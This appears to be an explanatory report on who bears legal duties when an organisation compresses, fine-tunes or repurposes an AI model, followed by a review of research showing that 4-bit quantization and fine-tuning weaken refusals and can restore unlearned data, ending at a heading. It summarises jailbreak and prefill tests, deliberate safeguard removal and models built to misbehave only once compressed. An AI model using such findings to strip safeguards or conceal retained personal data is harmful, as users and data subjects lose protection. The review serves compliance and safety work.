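# Who Is Responsible for an AI Model After Its User Alters It: Data-Protection and Product-Safety Rules

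## What changes between a released model and the one that runs?

Organizations often change the artificial intelligence (AI) models they obtain from others, such as the language models behind chatbots. A hospital or software firm might shrink a model to fit its own computers, train it further on its own documents, or give it a job its developer did not have in mind. Such changes can alter how the model behaves and who is responsible for it, because European law assigns duties by role, and an organization that changes a model may take on a role it did not hold when it merely used one.

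The original developer is the party that trained and released the model, and the released model is the version it made available. A model consumer is whoever then obtains and runs that model, usually an organization rather than the private "consumer" of consumer law. A model consumer that changes the model or its use becomes a modifier. EU guidance uses the term "downstream modifier".

### Weights, and how they reach the model consumer

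A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer runs text through the model in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. It compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training and keeps the weights fixed. To generate text, a program converts the input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

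A model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Its grammar, its refusal of dangerous requests and any trace of a particular person from the training text all depend on the same numbers. A developer therefore cannot delete one person's data as it could delete a database entry, and a modifier who changes the weights for one reason may disturb something unrelated.

Some developers publish the weights for download. Anyone who downloads them can change them in any way their computers allow, and the developer can neither see the result nor recall the file. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, so customers only send and receive text. Several of these services also fine-tune a private copy of the model on a customer's dataset, which lets the developer screen the data or withdraw the copy. Hosting companies run downloadable models for paying customers and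 sometimes compress them first, so a customer can end up using an altered model without having altered it.

### Making a model smaller

People compress models, making them smaller or cheaper to run, mainly to save memory. Developers commonly train and test a model at its full precision of 16 bits per weight. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so 8 billion weights fill about 16 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits per weight, they fill about 4 GB, plus a little overhead. The larger file needs an expensive graphics processor, while the smaller one fits on a good laptop. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB, so it needs roughly one data-center processor instead of several. The compressed model also runs faster, because the computer must read essentially all the weights from memory for each token it generates.

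Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it to a coarser grid. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Plain rounding needs no data and takes minutes. More careful methods run a small sample of text through the model to find which rounding errors do the most damage, and may take about an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights. These methods use the sample only to guide the rounding, so the model learns nothing new from it.

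Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. It either sets individual weights to zero or removes blocks as large as a whole layer. Choosing which weights to remove takes about as much data and computing as careful quantization. Heavy pruning damages the output, and engineers usually repair it with further training, which requires more data and computing.

Distillation, by contrast, produces a new model. Engineers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" on a large set of texts or questions. This training may take days or weeks on many processors. The student typically has its own weights and resembles the teacher only in behavior.

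### Training a model further

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on a smaller, chosen set of new data, such as a law firm's contracts or a set of example answers. It takes far less computing than the original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A developer that trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 7 × 10²³ operations. A modifier that fine-tunes that model on 20 million tokens, or about 200 books, uses about 10¹⁸ operations, less than two millionths as many.

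Memory is the harder constraint. Training all the weights with the usual method takes around 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for this model, because the computer must store running records for every weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on beside them. A typical add-on for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the nearly 17 million in the block. The modifier can keep the add-on as a separate small file or merge it into the model.

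Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. Retraining from scratch without the data reliably achieves this, but it takes as much computation as the original training, and hardly anyone does it for a large model. The usual substitute is a short extra round of training that makes the unwanted text less likely, while using a sample of ordinary text to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. This needs no new information, but it does need the data being removed, and it takes about as much computation as a small fine-tuning run. The resulting changes to the weights are often slight, so rounding the weights afterwards may undo them.

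### Changes that leave the weights alone

A model consumer can also change a great deal without altering the model's weights. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg rank the ways of customizing a general-purpose model from low to high. Careful wording of the prompt is at the bottom, followed by settings such as "temperature", which governs how random the output is, and retrieval, in which a program looks up the organization's own documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Fine-tuning is near the top, and distillation is at the top.

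Hacker and Holweg's scale has no entry for quantization or pruning, and it is not obvious where either would go. Rounding to 4 bits alters nearly every weight in a model, but the aim is to make the model smaller, not to customize it. Conversely, a model that once drafted letters may be used to sort job applicants without any change to the model itself. Hacker and Holweg treat any output as the joint work of the developer and the customizer, whose share grows with the extent of the changes. That seems right as a description, but the amount of customization is a poor guide to how much a change matters.

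The law also distinguishes between a model and a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its trained weights and its architecture (how its calculations are arranged), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, as well as the academic literature, and found that definitions are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where the model ends and the system begins.

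Sun and colleagues describe two cases that show why the difference between a model and the system built on it matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to the system rather than the underlying model because components the developers had added drew out the behavior. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the collection of personal data to train its underlying model. The service returned after its developer, OpenAI, gave users more information, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have stayed in the model's weights throughout.

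### The roles in law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the central role is that of the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, says in its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that these roles must be determined case by case for each processing operation. A company can be the controller for one step in a model's life and a processor for the next.

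The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the roles in the EU AI Act. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. An organization can also become the provider of a system, though not of a model, by "putting into service" the system, which includes first use by the organization that built it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems; large language models are the standard example.

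In product law, the manufacturer is the party with primary responsibility for a product's safety. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, this is anyone who develops or produces a product, has one designed or made, or puts their own name on it. Someone who develops a product purely for their own use is also a manufacturer. The directive expressly includes software as a product. According to Recital 13, an explanatory passage reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and AI systems are one example.

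One organisation can hold several of these roles at once. Suppose a bank writes its own program for screening job applicants and uses it under its own name. The bank is a controller because it decides why and how to process the applicants' data. It is also a provider because it developed an AI system and put it into service, and a deployer because it uses that system. Under the Product Liability Directive, it is the manufacturer of software for its own use. Under *Recital 83* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an operator that acts in several roles at once must fulfil the duties of all of them.

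*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how one kind of operator can become another, mainly through Article 25 of the Act, and interprets this as a way of making accountability follow control. The crucial concept for anyone who modifies a model is "substantial modification", a change large enough for the law to treat the product as new. The AI Act and product-liability law each have their own test for it.

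### The laws and their dates

*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the AI Act as product-safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a direct expression of a fundamental right. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note, explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

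| Law | What it regulates | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data: the processing of personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Product: consumer products, where no more specific EU safety rule covers the risk | 13 December 2024 |
| AI Act, general-purpose AI models | Model | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in listed fields of use (Annex III) | System | 2 December 2027 |
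| AI Act, high-risk systems tied to regulated products (Annex I) | System | 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Damage from defective products, including software | Products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |

Both dates for high-risk systems come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament note, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

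The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the Annex III group as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The Annex I group covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that their enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

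These laws apply side by side. The European Union's amending regulation restates that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, except for two articles on bias correction and supervised test environments. The Product Liability Directive also leaves data-protection law unchanged. Anyone who modifies a model has to check each law separately, because the same change may matter a great deal under one law and not at all under another.

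### A clinic network alters a model

A hypothetical case brings the changes together. A developer trains a general-purpose language model with 8 billion weights on text that includes personal data about a named person. Before release it applies unlearning to remove that person's data. It tests the model at full precision, finds that the model no longer produces the data, and publishes the weights for download. A network of clinics downloads them and takes four steps:

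1. It quantizes the model from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight.
2. It fine-tunes the model on its own clinical notes.
3. It uses the model to rank emergency patients by urgency.
4. It supplies the altered model to other clinics.

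## Do a model's safety properties survive compression and fine-tuning?

The clinic network's first two steps, quantizing the model to 4 bits and fine-tuning it on clinical notes, can both change how safely the model behaves. In experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data has repeatedly made models more likely to answer harmful requests. After quantization to 4 bits, some models behave much like the originals, others refuse far less, and a few refuse more.

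### What a safety test measures

A safety property is a pattern in a model's outputs that testers can measure. For refusal, they send the model a few hundred harmful requests and record the share it answers. For fairness, they compare error rates between groups. For example, they might check whether a model that ranks patients by urgency underestimates it more often for women than for men. For calibration, they compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. For truthfulness, they often ask questions that many people get wrong and check whether the model repeats the common mistake.

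Each safety test result describes one set of weights, run at one precision and with particular settings. Developers normally test the version they are about to release, because the altered copies do not exist yet. Results also depend on the scoring method. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, counted refusals in two ways, by searching for typical refusal phrases and by asking another AI model to judge the answers. For one 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points.

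### What compression does

In an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested three language models under five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness. A 4-bit model remained as trustworthy as its original, and moderate quantization sometimes improved ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, trustworthiness fell sharply. Pruning did more damage than quantization, and the damage was significant once half the weights were removed. Researchers have since concentrated on quantization and found that quantizing to 4 bits does not reliably preserve safety.

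*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) compared four quantization methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using 1,067 difficult prompts and an AI judge that agreed with human raters 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers the judge rated safe.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
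| Full precision | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit, QuIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2-bit, AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| 2-bit, QuIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which leaves the most influential parts of the model unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. One 2-bit version of Llama was safer than one of the 4-bit versions. Human raters confirmed QUIK's result on Llama, judging 7.4% of answers unsafe at full precision and 7.8% with 4-bit QUIK. They judged 13.5% unsafe for the 2-bit QuIP# version.

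An ordinary quality check can miss the damage that compression does to a model's safety. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while the main quality score dropped by less than 2 points or rose. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B after compression with GPTQ, a widely used 4-bit method. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. A company that tested safety only if quality looked doubtful would have approved that model.

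A higher refusal rate can also mislead. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B with 400 "jailbreak" prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The model complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version had not become better at recognizing harm. In an exploratory comparison, its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points.

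Kaya found the opposite shift in Qwen2.5 3B, using a test that gives the model the first few words of a compliant answer and checks whether it continues. The share of replies that continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2% when judged by an AI, and by considerably more when labeled by humans. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

There is less evidence on bias and truthfulness. According to Kharinaev and colleagues' review of earlier work, Jin and colleagues found that social biases mostly stayed the same after quantization, while truthfulness dropped significantly at 2 bits with GPTQ. Xu and colleagues found that extreme quantization caused unpredictable harm in how models portray people, and that it affected protected groups more. In Kharinaev and colleagues' own multiple-choice test, Llama scored 68.9 on questions about unfairness and bias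 at full precision, between 64.3 and 70.9 at 4 bits, and 52.5 in one 2-bit version.

Multiple-choice scores need caution, though, because a model can evidently pick the safe option from a list and still write something dangerous when asked. Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a copy of Llama whose refusals had been deliberately disabled. It got the same average score as the original, 73.9, even though human raters judged 37% of its free-form answers unsafe.

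### Why the results differ

The number of bits explains part of the variation. None of Kaya's 8-bit models had a significantly different refusal rate after correction for multiple tests. In Kadadekar's data, formats with 5 or more bits changed refusal by less than 3 points. Safety problems are common at 2 and 3 bits. At 4 bits, the outcome depends heavily on the method and the model.

Size probably matters too, with smaller models losing more of their tendency to refuse. With the AWQ and GPTQ methods, Kadadekar measured refusal losses of 62 to 68 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 21 to 23 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 12 to 16 points for Mistral 7B. This pattern rests on a handful of models, and Kadadekar warns against extending the results to models with 13 billion weights or more. Almost all the models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

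Knowing which compression method was used is not enough to predict whether a model's safety properties will survive. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by 23 points after compression with AWQ, whereas Kaya found no significant shift in the same model with the same method. The two studies used different prompts and produced their compressed files with different software. Kaya argues that each compressed file has its own pattern of rounding errors, so two audits can disagree about models that are nominally the same.

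Kaya tested that explanation by altering the rounding errors. Shuffling them, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, shifted the models' behavior in both directions, with almost no change on average. Reversing the sign of every error tended to reverse the effect, and doubling the errors made it larger. The particular errors therefore mattered more than their overall size. When Kaya applied only half the real error to Llama, a standard measure of how well it predicts text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

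### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The evidence on fine-tuning is more consistent. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of questions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and found that both had become less safe. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 31.8% of the instructions. The losses were uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weakest categories, which an average score would hide.

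Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated this kind of experiment on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on versions of Dolly and Alpaca without any safety-related questions, repeated each run five times with different random seeds, and tested 150 saved versions on 440 unsafe requests. Training on the original answers made the models substantially more compliant in every case. The increase varied by chance, and one version of Llama fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests with identical data and settings.

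However, a model can comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the models' answers to requests for hate speech were. After fine-tuning, Mistral's answers became more toxic but Llama's changed little, and some of the answers that counted as compliance were essentially harmless.

Narrower training data can have a similar effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded more often after Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were trained on school mathematics, sentiment labels or computer code. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, who found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most. Clinical notes often contain many lists, but only a test would show whether they have the same effect.

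The clinic network compresses its model and then fine-tunes it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested several methods that combine the two steps. At full precision, Llama 2 7B followed 0.3% of harmful instructions. Three of these methods, applied at 4 bits with harmless conversations as training data, each raised that rate, to between 16.9% and 42.3%. QLoRA, a form of LoRA for quantized models that the clinic network might well use, produced the highest rate.

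Using 8 bits in these combined methods helped very little, with results ranging from 15.1% to 41.7%. This suggests that fine-tuning did much of the damage. Rounding may also have contributed, because Chen and colleagues measured 10.5% with 8-bit AWQ, which has no fine-tuning step. That loss is larger than Kaya saw in any 8-bit model, which is a reason not to treat 8 bits as a guarantee that safety properties will survive.

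All these modifiers meant well, but a modifier can also remove safeguards deliberately, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

### Why safety behavior is easy to disturb

Developers add most safety behavior late, after a model has learned from a very large amount of text, and this safety training changes the model comparatively little. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes several explanations of why the safety behavior is fragile. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A reply that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, so a small change in the probability of those opening words can reverse the whole answer. Another is that safety depends on a small share of the weights. A third is "elasticity", the tendency of a model under further training to return toward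 the behavior it learned from its original, much larger body of text.

Fine-tuning data can also weaken a model's safety. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets consist of requests followed by helpful answers, so training on them does not reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it. Fraser and colleagues provide some evidence that the new content matters more than fine-tuning itself. When they trained Llama on the same questions but with answers Llama had written, safety fell only slightly.

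Some compression methods use a text sample, called calibration data, to guide the rounding, and aim to reproduce the original model's outputs. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that this goal is incomplete because it treats every token alike, while safety depends on relatively few. Calibration data is also usually general text. The paper's own experiments used 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A rounding error that affects only refusals will hardly show up in such a sample, so the method does little to prevent it.

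These explanations are plausible, but they do not yet predict which compressed models will fail. Kadadekar identified neurons (small computing units within the model) that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, and found that they had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this extra error appeared across the compressed models, including those that still refused harmful requests. Changes in the models' confidence were no better at identifying the dangerous versions. Kaya found that rounding shifted an internal signal associated with refusal, but that similar shifts occurred in models whose behavior stayed the same.

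### Keeping safety through compression

The simplest precaution is to round less. An 8-bit version of the clinic network's model needs about 8 GB of memory instead of 4, which many organizations could manage. Where memory is tighter, engineers can design the compression to preserve safety or repair the model afterwards.

Wee and colleagues take the first approach. Their method chooses the rounding so that the compressed model stays close to the safety-trained original and away from an earlier version that had no safety training. For Llama 2 7B, this took about 26 minutes on one data-center processor, compared with 22 minutes for the comparable method without the safety term. On a multiple-choice safety test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 at full precision, 57.5 after the ordinary method and 60.1 after theirs. For Qwen2 7B, the gain over the ordinary method was only 0.3 points. The method adds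 little computing time, but the modifier needs the earlier version of the model, which developers do not always publish. Kharinaev and colleagues also found that the same multiple-choice test failed to detect a model stripped of its refusals, so these gains are weak evidence of how the compressed models answer harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, repairs a model after compression. It gives the same prompts to the original and compressed models and trains the compressed one toward the original's answers, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, this cut the share of harmful instructions followed from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours on one processor. A 2-bit version still followed 12.4% after the repair.

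Wee and colleagues object that such repairs need extra curated data and give up some of compression's efficiency gains. The efficiency objection is reasonable where Q-resafe keeps some weights at 16 bits. The data objection is weaker, because the two models generate the training answers and nobody has to label them.

An organization that fine-tunes a model before compressing it can also use the compression step to restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in less than 40 minutes for a 7B model on a single consumer graphics card.

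Developers can also limit the damage during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further benefit (22.1%), and the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* adapts techniques from continual learning, the study of how to teach models new tasks without erasing old ones.

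All these methods have modest computing costs. Testing the result may well cost more, because none of them restores the original behavior reliably enough for a modifier to skip the tests.

### What a full-precision test report shows

A test report on the released model shows how one set of weights behaved on certain prompts under certain settings. It gives the clinic network a baseline and may help it choose between models. If the network only rounded the weights to 8 bits, the reported refusal rate would probably still be a fair guide, though individual answers could differ. With Kaya's 8-bit models, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction roughly canceled out.

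The report does not establish the refusal rate of the network's actual model, which has been compressed to 4 bits and fine-tuned, and the experiments on fine-tuning give good reason to expect a rate lower than the original's. A good score on medical questions would not establish the rate either, nor would someone else's test of "the 4-bit version" unless it used the same file. A paired test, which gives the same prompts to the original and the altered model and compares their refusal rates, would help. Even that cannot rule out a hidden defect in the original, because someone can build a model that passes tests at full precision and misbehaves once compressed.

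A test of the altered model also goes out of date when the network retrains the model on newer notes. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, examined the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned models and found no reports of how often a repeat of the training fails. In one of their experiments, they repeatedly trained a model to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, and about one run in five fell short of the required accuracy. They also cite research showing that training runs with similar accuracy can differ in how their errors are distributed across demographic groups.

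That last point matters for a model that ranks emergency patients. The developer tested a general-purpose model and had no reason to compare error rates in triage, so its report doesn't cover them even for the original model. The developer's finding that the model no longer produces the named person's data also comes from a test at full precision, so it doesn't cover the compressed model.

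## Can compression bring back data a model was made to forget?

Quantizing a model to 4 bits can bring back text its developer had removed by unlearning. In the best-known experiments, models that reproduced little of this text at full precision reproduced much of it at 4 bits, while quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. Two studies from 2026 found smaller or less consistent effects. Compression can also reduce how much training text a model reproduces, but not reliably enough to count as erasure.

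### Why developers use unlearning

The developer in the clinic example may have removed the named person's data at that person's request, which EU data-protection law allows in some circumstances. Retraining the model without the relevant pages would mean repeating the original training for every such request, whereas unlearning takes little enough computation to repeat.

Unlearning is hard to verify because an unlearned model has already processed the pages, unlike a model retrained without them. The developer must therefore test for what remains, and the claims the developer can support depend on the tests used.

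In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues with the original words. If it does, someone can get the data out. In a question-answering test, the tester asks about the content. A correct answer shows that the model can supply the information, but it may have learned it from another source or guessed. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular record was in the training data. It usually relies on the model predicting its training records more confidently than similar new ones. It can reveal that a developer once used a record without revealing what the record contains. Even that fact may be sensitive, for example if all the records came from patients with one disease.

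### How rounding cancels a small change

Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.410 to 0.400, in a block of weights that spans a range of 2. A 4-bit grid has 16 values, which divide the range into 15 steps of about 0.133. An 8-bit grid has 256 values and 255 steps of about 0.0078. The software divides each weight by the step, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies by the step again:

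rounded weight = step × round(weight ÷ step)

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| 8-bit grid | 52 steps = 0.408 | 51 steps = 0.400 |
| 4-bit grid | 3 steps = 0.400 | 3 steps = 0.400 |

On the 4-bit grid, every weight between about 0.333 and 0.467 becomes 0.400. Unlearning would have had to push this weight below 0.333, nearly eight times as far as it did, to change the rounded value. A small change affects the rounded value only when the weight is near the edge of its interval. If weights are spread evenly across their intervals, a change of 0.010 crosses an edge about 7.5% of the time. Quantizing the unlearned model therefore produces nearly the same weights as quantizing the original.

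Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits adds no information about the named person, so anything the 4-bit model can reproduce must already have been implicit in the unlearned weights. A small correction to those weights had kept it out of the outputs. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes quantization as masking that correction, the unlearning update.

### Why unlearning makes such small changes

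The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text. Without restraint, it ruins the model. Developers therefore add a second objective, which penalizes the model for getting worse on a "retain set" of text it should still handle. Training then minimizes

forgetting loss + α × retain loss,

where a larger α gives more protection to the rest of the model's abilities. On MUSE, a common unlearning benchmark, gradient ascent cost 18% of the model's performance with a retain objective and nearly 100% without one.

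Developers also use a low learning rate, which limits how far each training step moves the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that three popular unlearning benchmarks used peak rates of 10⁻⁵ or less. Meta originally trained Llama 3 8B at rates of up to 3 × 10⁻⁴.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how little room this leaves. If the retain loss may rise by at most ε and training changes n weights, each weight can typically move by no more than

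√(2ε ÷ (n × F)),

where F measures how sensitive the retain loss is to those weights. With ε = 0.02, F around 1 and all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B in play, the limit is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. They put the smallest step of a common 4-bit format at about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ for this model, roughly 380 times as large.

### How much came back in the 2024 experiments

Zhang and colleagues used two collections from MUSE: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They started with models with 7 billion weights that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned to learn these texts well. They tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. They ran each method alone and with each of two retain objectives. One continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other keeps the model's output probabilities on that set close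 to the original model's.

With a retain objective, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the results were close to those at full precision. The table gives the extraction scores for Harry Potter; a score of 100 means the model continued every passage exactly.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
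| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + output matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + output matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The recovery percentage depends on the baseline. For gradient ascent with output matching, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to about 89%. The 89% comes from dividing a score of 75.6 by the original model's 4-bit score of 85.3. Measured against the original at full precision, recovery would be 76%, which is still very large.

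The question-answering results are less dramatic. The same model's score rose from 15.1 to 34.6 when quantized, close to the original's 36.8 at 4 bits. But the model retrained without the novels scored 24.1 at 4 bits, probably because the retain set included a fan wiki about the books. Much of what the quantized model could answer could therefore be learned without the novels.

Even before quantization, a membership inference test could detect that the novels had been in the unlearned model's training data. On a scale where zero matches a model retrained without the novels, the original model scored −57.5 and the unlearned model −40.8. After quantization to 4 bits, the unlearned model scored −60.0.

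On the news articles, the more careful rounding methods GPTQ and AWQ gave results similar to plain rounding. Gradient ascent without a retain objective kept the extraction score at zero after 4-bit quantization, but the model also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the clinic example, using facts about famous people. Gradient ascent lowered the question-answering score from 76.4 to 27.6, and compressing the model to 4 bits raised it to 49.3. After NPO, the same compression raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7. When they instead trained the model to reply that it did not know the answer, compression raised the score from 25.7 to 47.3.

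### Why another study found smaller gaps

Sadhu and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used MUSE and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security. They defined the recovery gap as accuracy at 4 bits minus accuracy at full precision.

Their introduction reports gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 for gradient-based methods, but their main results are more mixed. With plain gradient ascent, the gap was 0.050 for Llama on the biology questions and zero on MUSE. The largest gap was 0.133, for Qwen on the computer-security questions after a variant of NPO. An appendix gives 0.233 for a combination that the main results put at 0.017, so the individual figures should be treated with caution.

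A gap of 0.05 and a retention rate of 83% measure different things. Llama answered 76.3% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning, 26.0% afterwards and 31.0% after quantization to 4 bits. That is a retention rate of 41%, although guessing among four options would already get 25% of the questions right. Quantization restored 5.0 of the 50.3 percentage points that unlearning had removed, or about 10%. In the Harry Potter example with gradient ascent and output matching, it restored 62.6 of 86.8 points, or about 72%.

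The choice of metric therefore explains only part of the difference, and the methods and starting models probably explain much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested whether recently fine-tuned models could continue exact passages, and they used retain objectives that kept the models usable. In Sadhu and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 60.3% to 23.5%, leaving little usable knowledge to recover. Qwen scored only 0.024 on MUSE before any unlearning, so quantization had almost nothing to bring back.

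### When the method of quantization changes the result

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The model had to forget 400 answers about 40 authors and keep 3,600 others. Khan and Sohel froze the model in a 4-bit format, trained only a LoRA add-on at 16 bits, and then simulated the effect of rounding in this setup.

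Four of the methods had cut accuracy on the questions the model was meant to forget to below 5%. After simulated 4-bit rounding, accuracy on those questions rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent, from 3.7% to 21.2% for SCRUB, from 0.8% to 15.1% for GradDiff and from 1.1% to 5.1% for SalUn. GradDiff had the lowest accuracy at full precision but the largest proportional increase after rounding. Accuracy on the retained questions barely changed.

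Khan and Sohel got a different result with real quantization software. They merged the add-on into the model's weights, saved the model at 16 bits and then quantized it, which is closer to what the clinic network does with a downloaded model. At 4 bits, accuracy after gradient ascent fell from 7.0% to 1.4%, so the unwanted answers did not return. At 8 bits, it rose from 7.0% to 11.0%, and accuracy after GradDiff rose from 4.3% to 7.1%.

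These figures conflict with Khan and Sohel's broader conclusion that 8-bit rounding is harmless. They based it on the simulation, where every method scored zero at 8 bits. But three of those methods had hardly removed anything, with accuracy of 57.5% to 63.6% at full precision, zero at 8 bits and 55.5% to 61.3% at 4 bits. Finer rounding should not destroy knowledge that coarser rounding preserves, so the simulated 8-bit rounding probably damaged the model.

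The disagreement about 4-bit quantization is unresolved. Zhang and colleagues saw strong recovery of forgotten data when they quantized whole models, while Khan and Sohel saw none. Khan and Sohel suggest that their 4-bit format further compresses the add-on's contribution. But if the add-on carries the unlearning, weakening it should bring the data back.

### Making unlearning last
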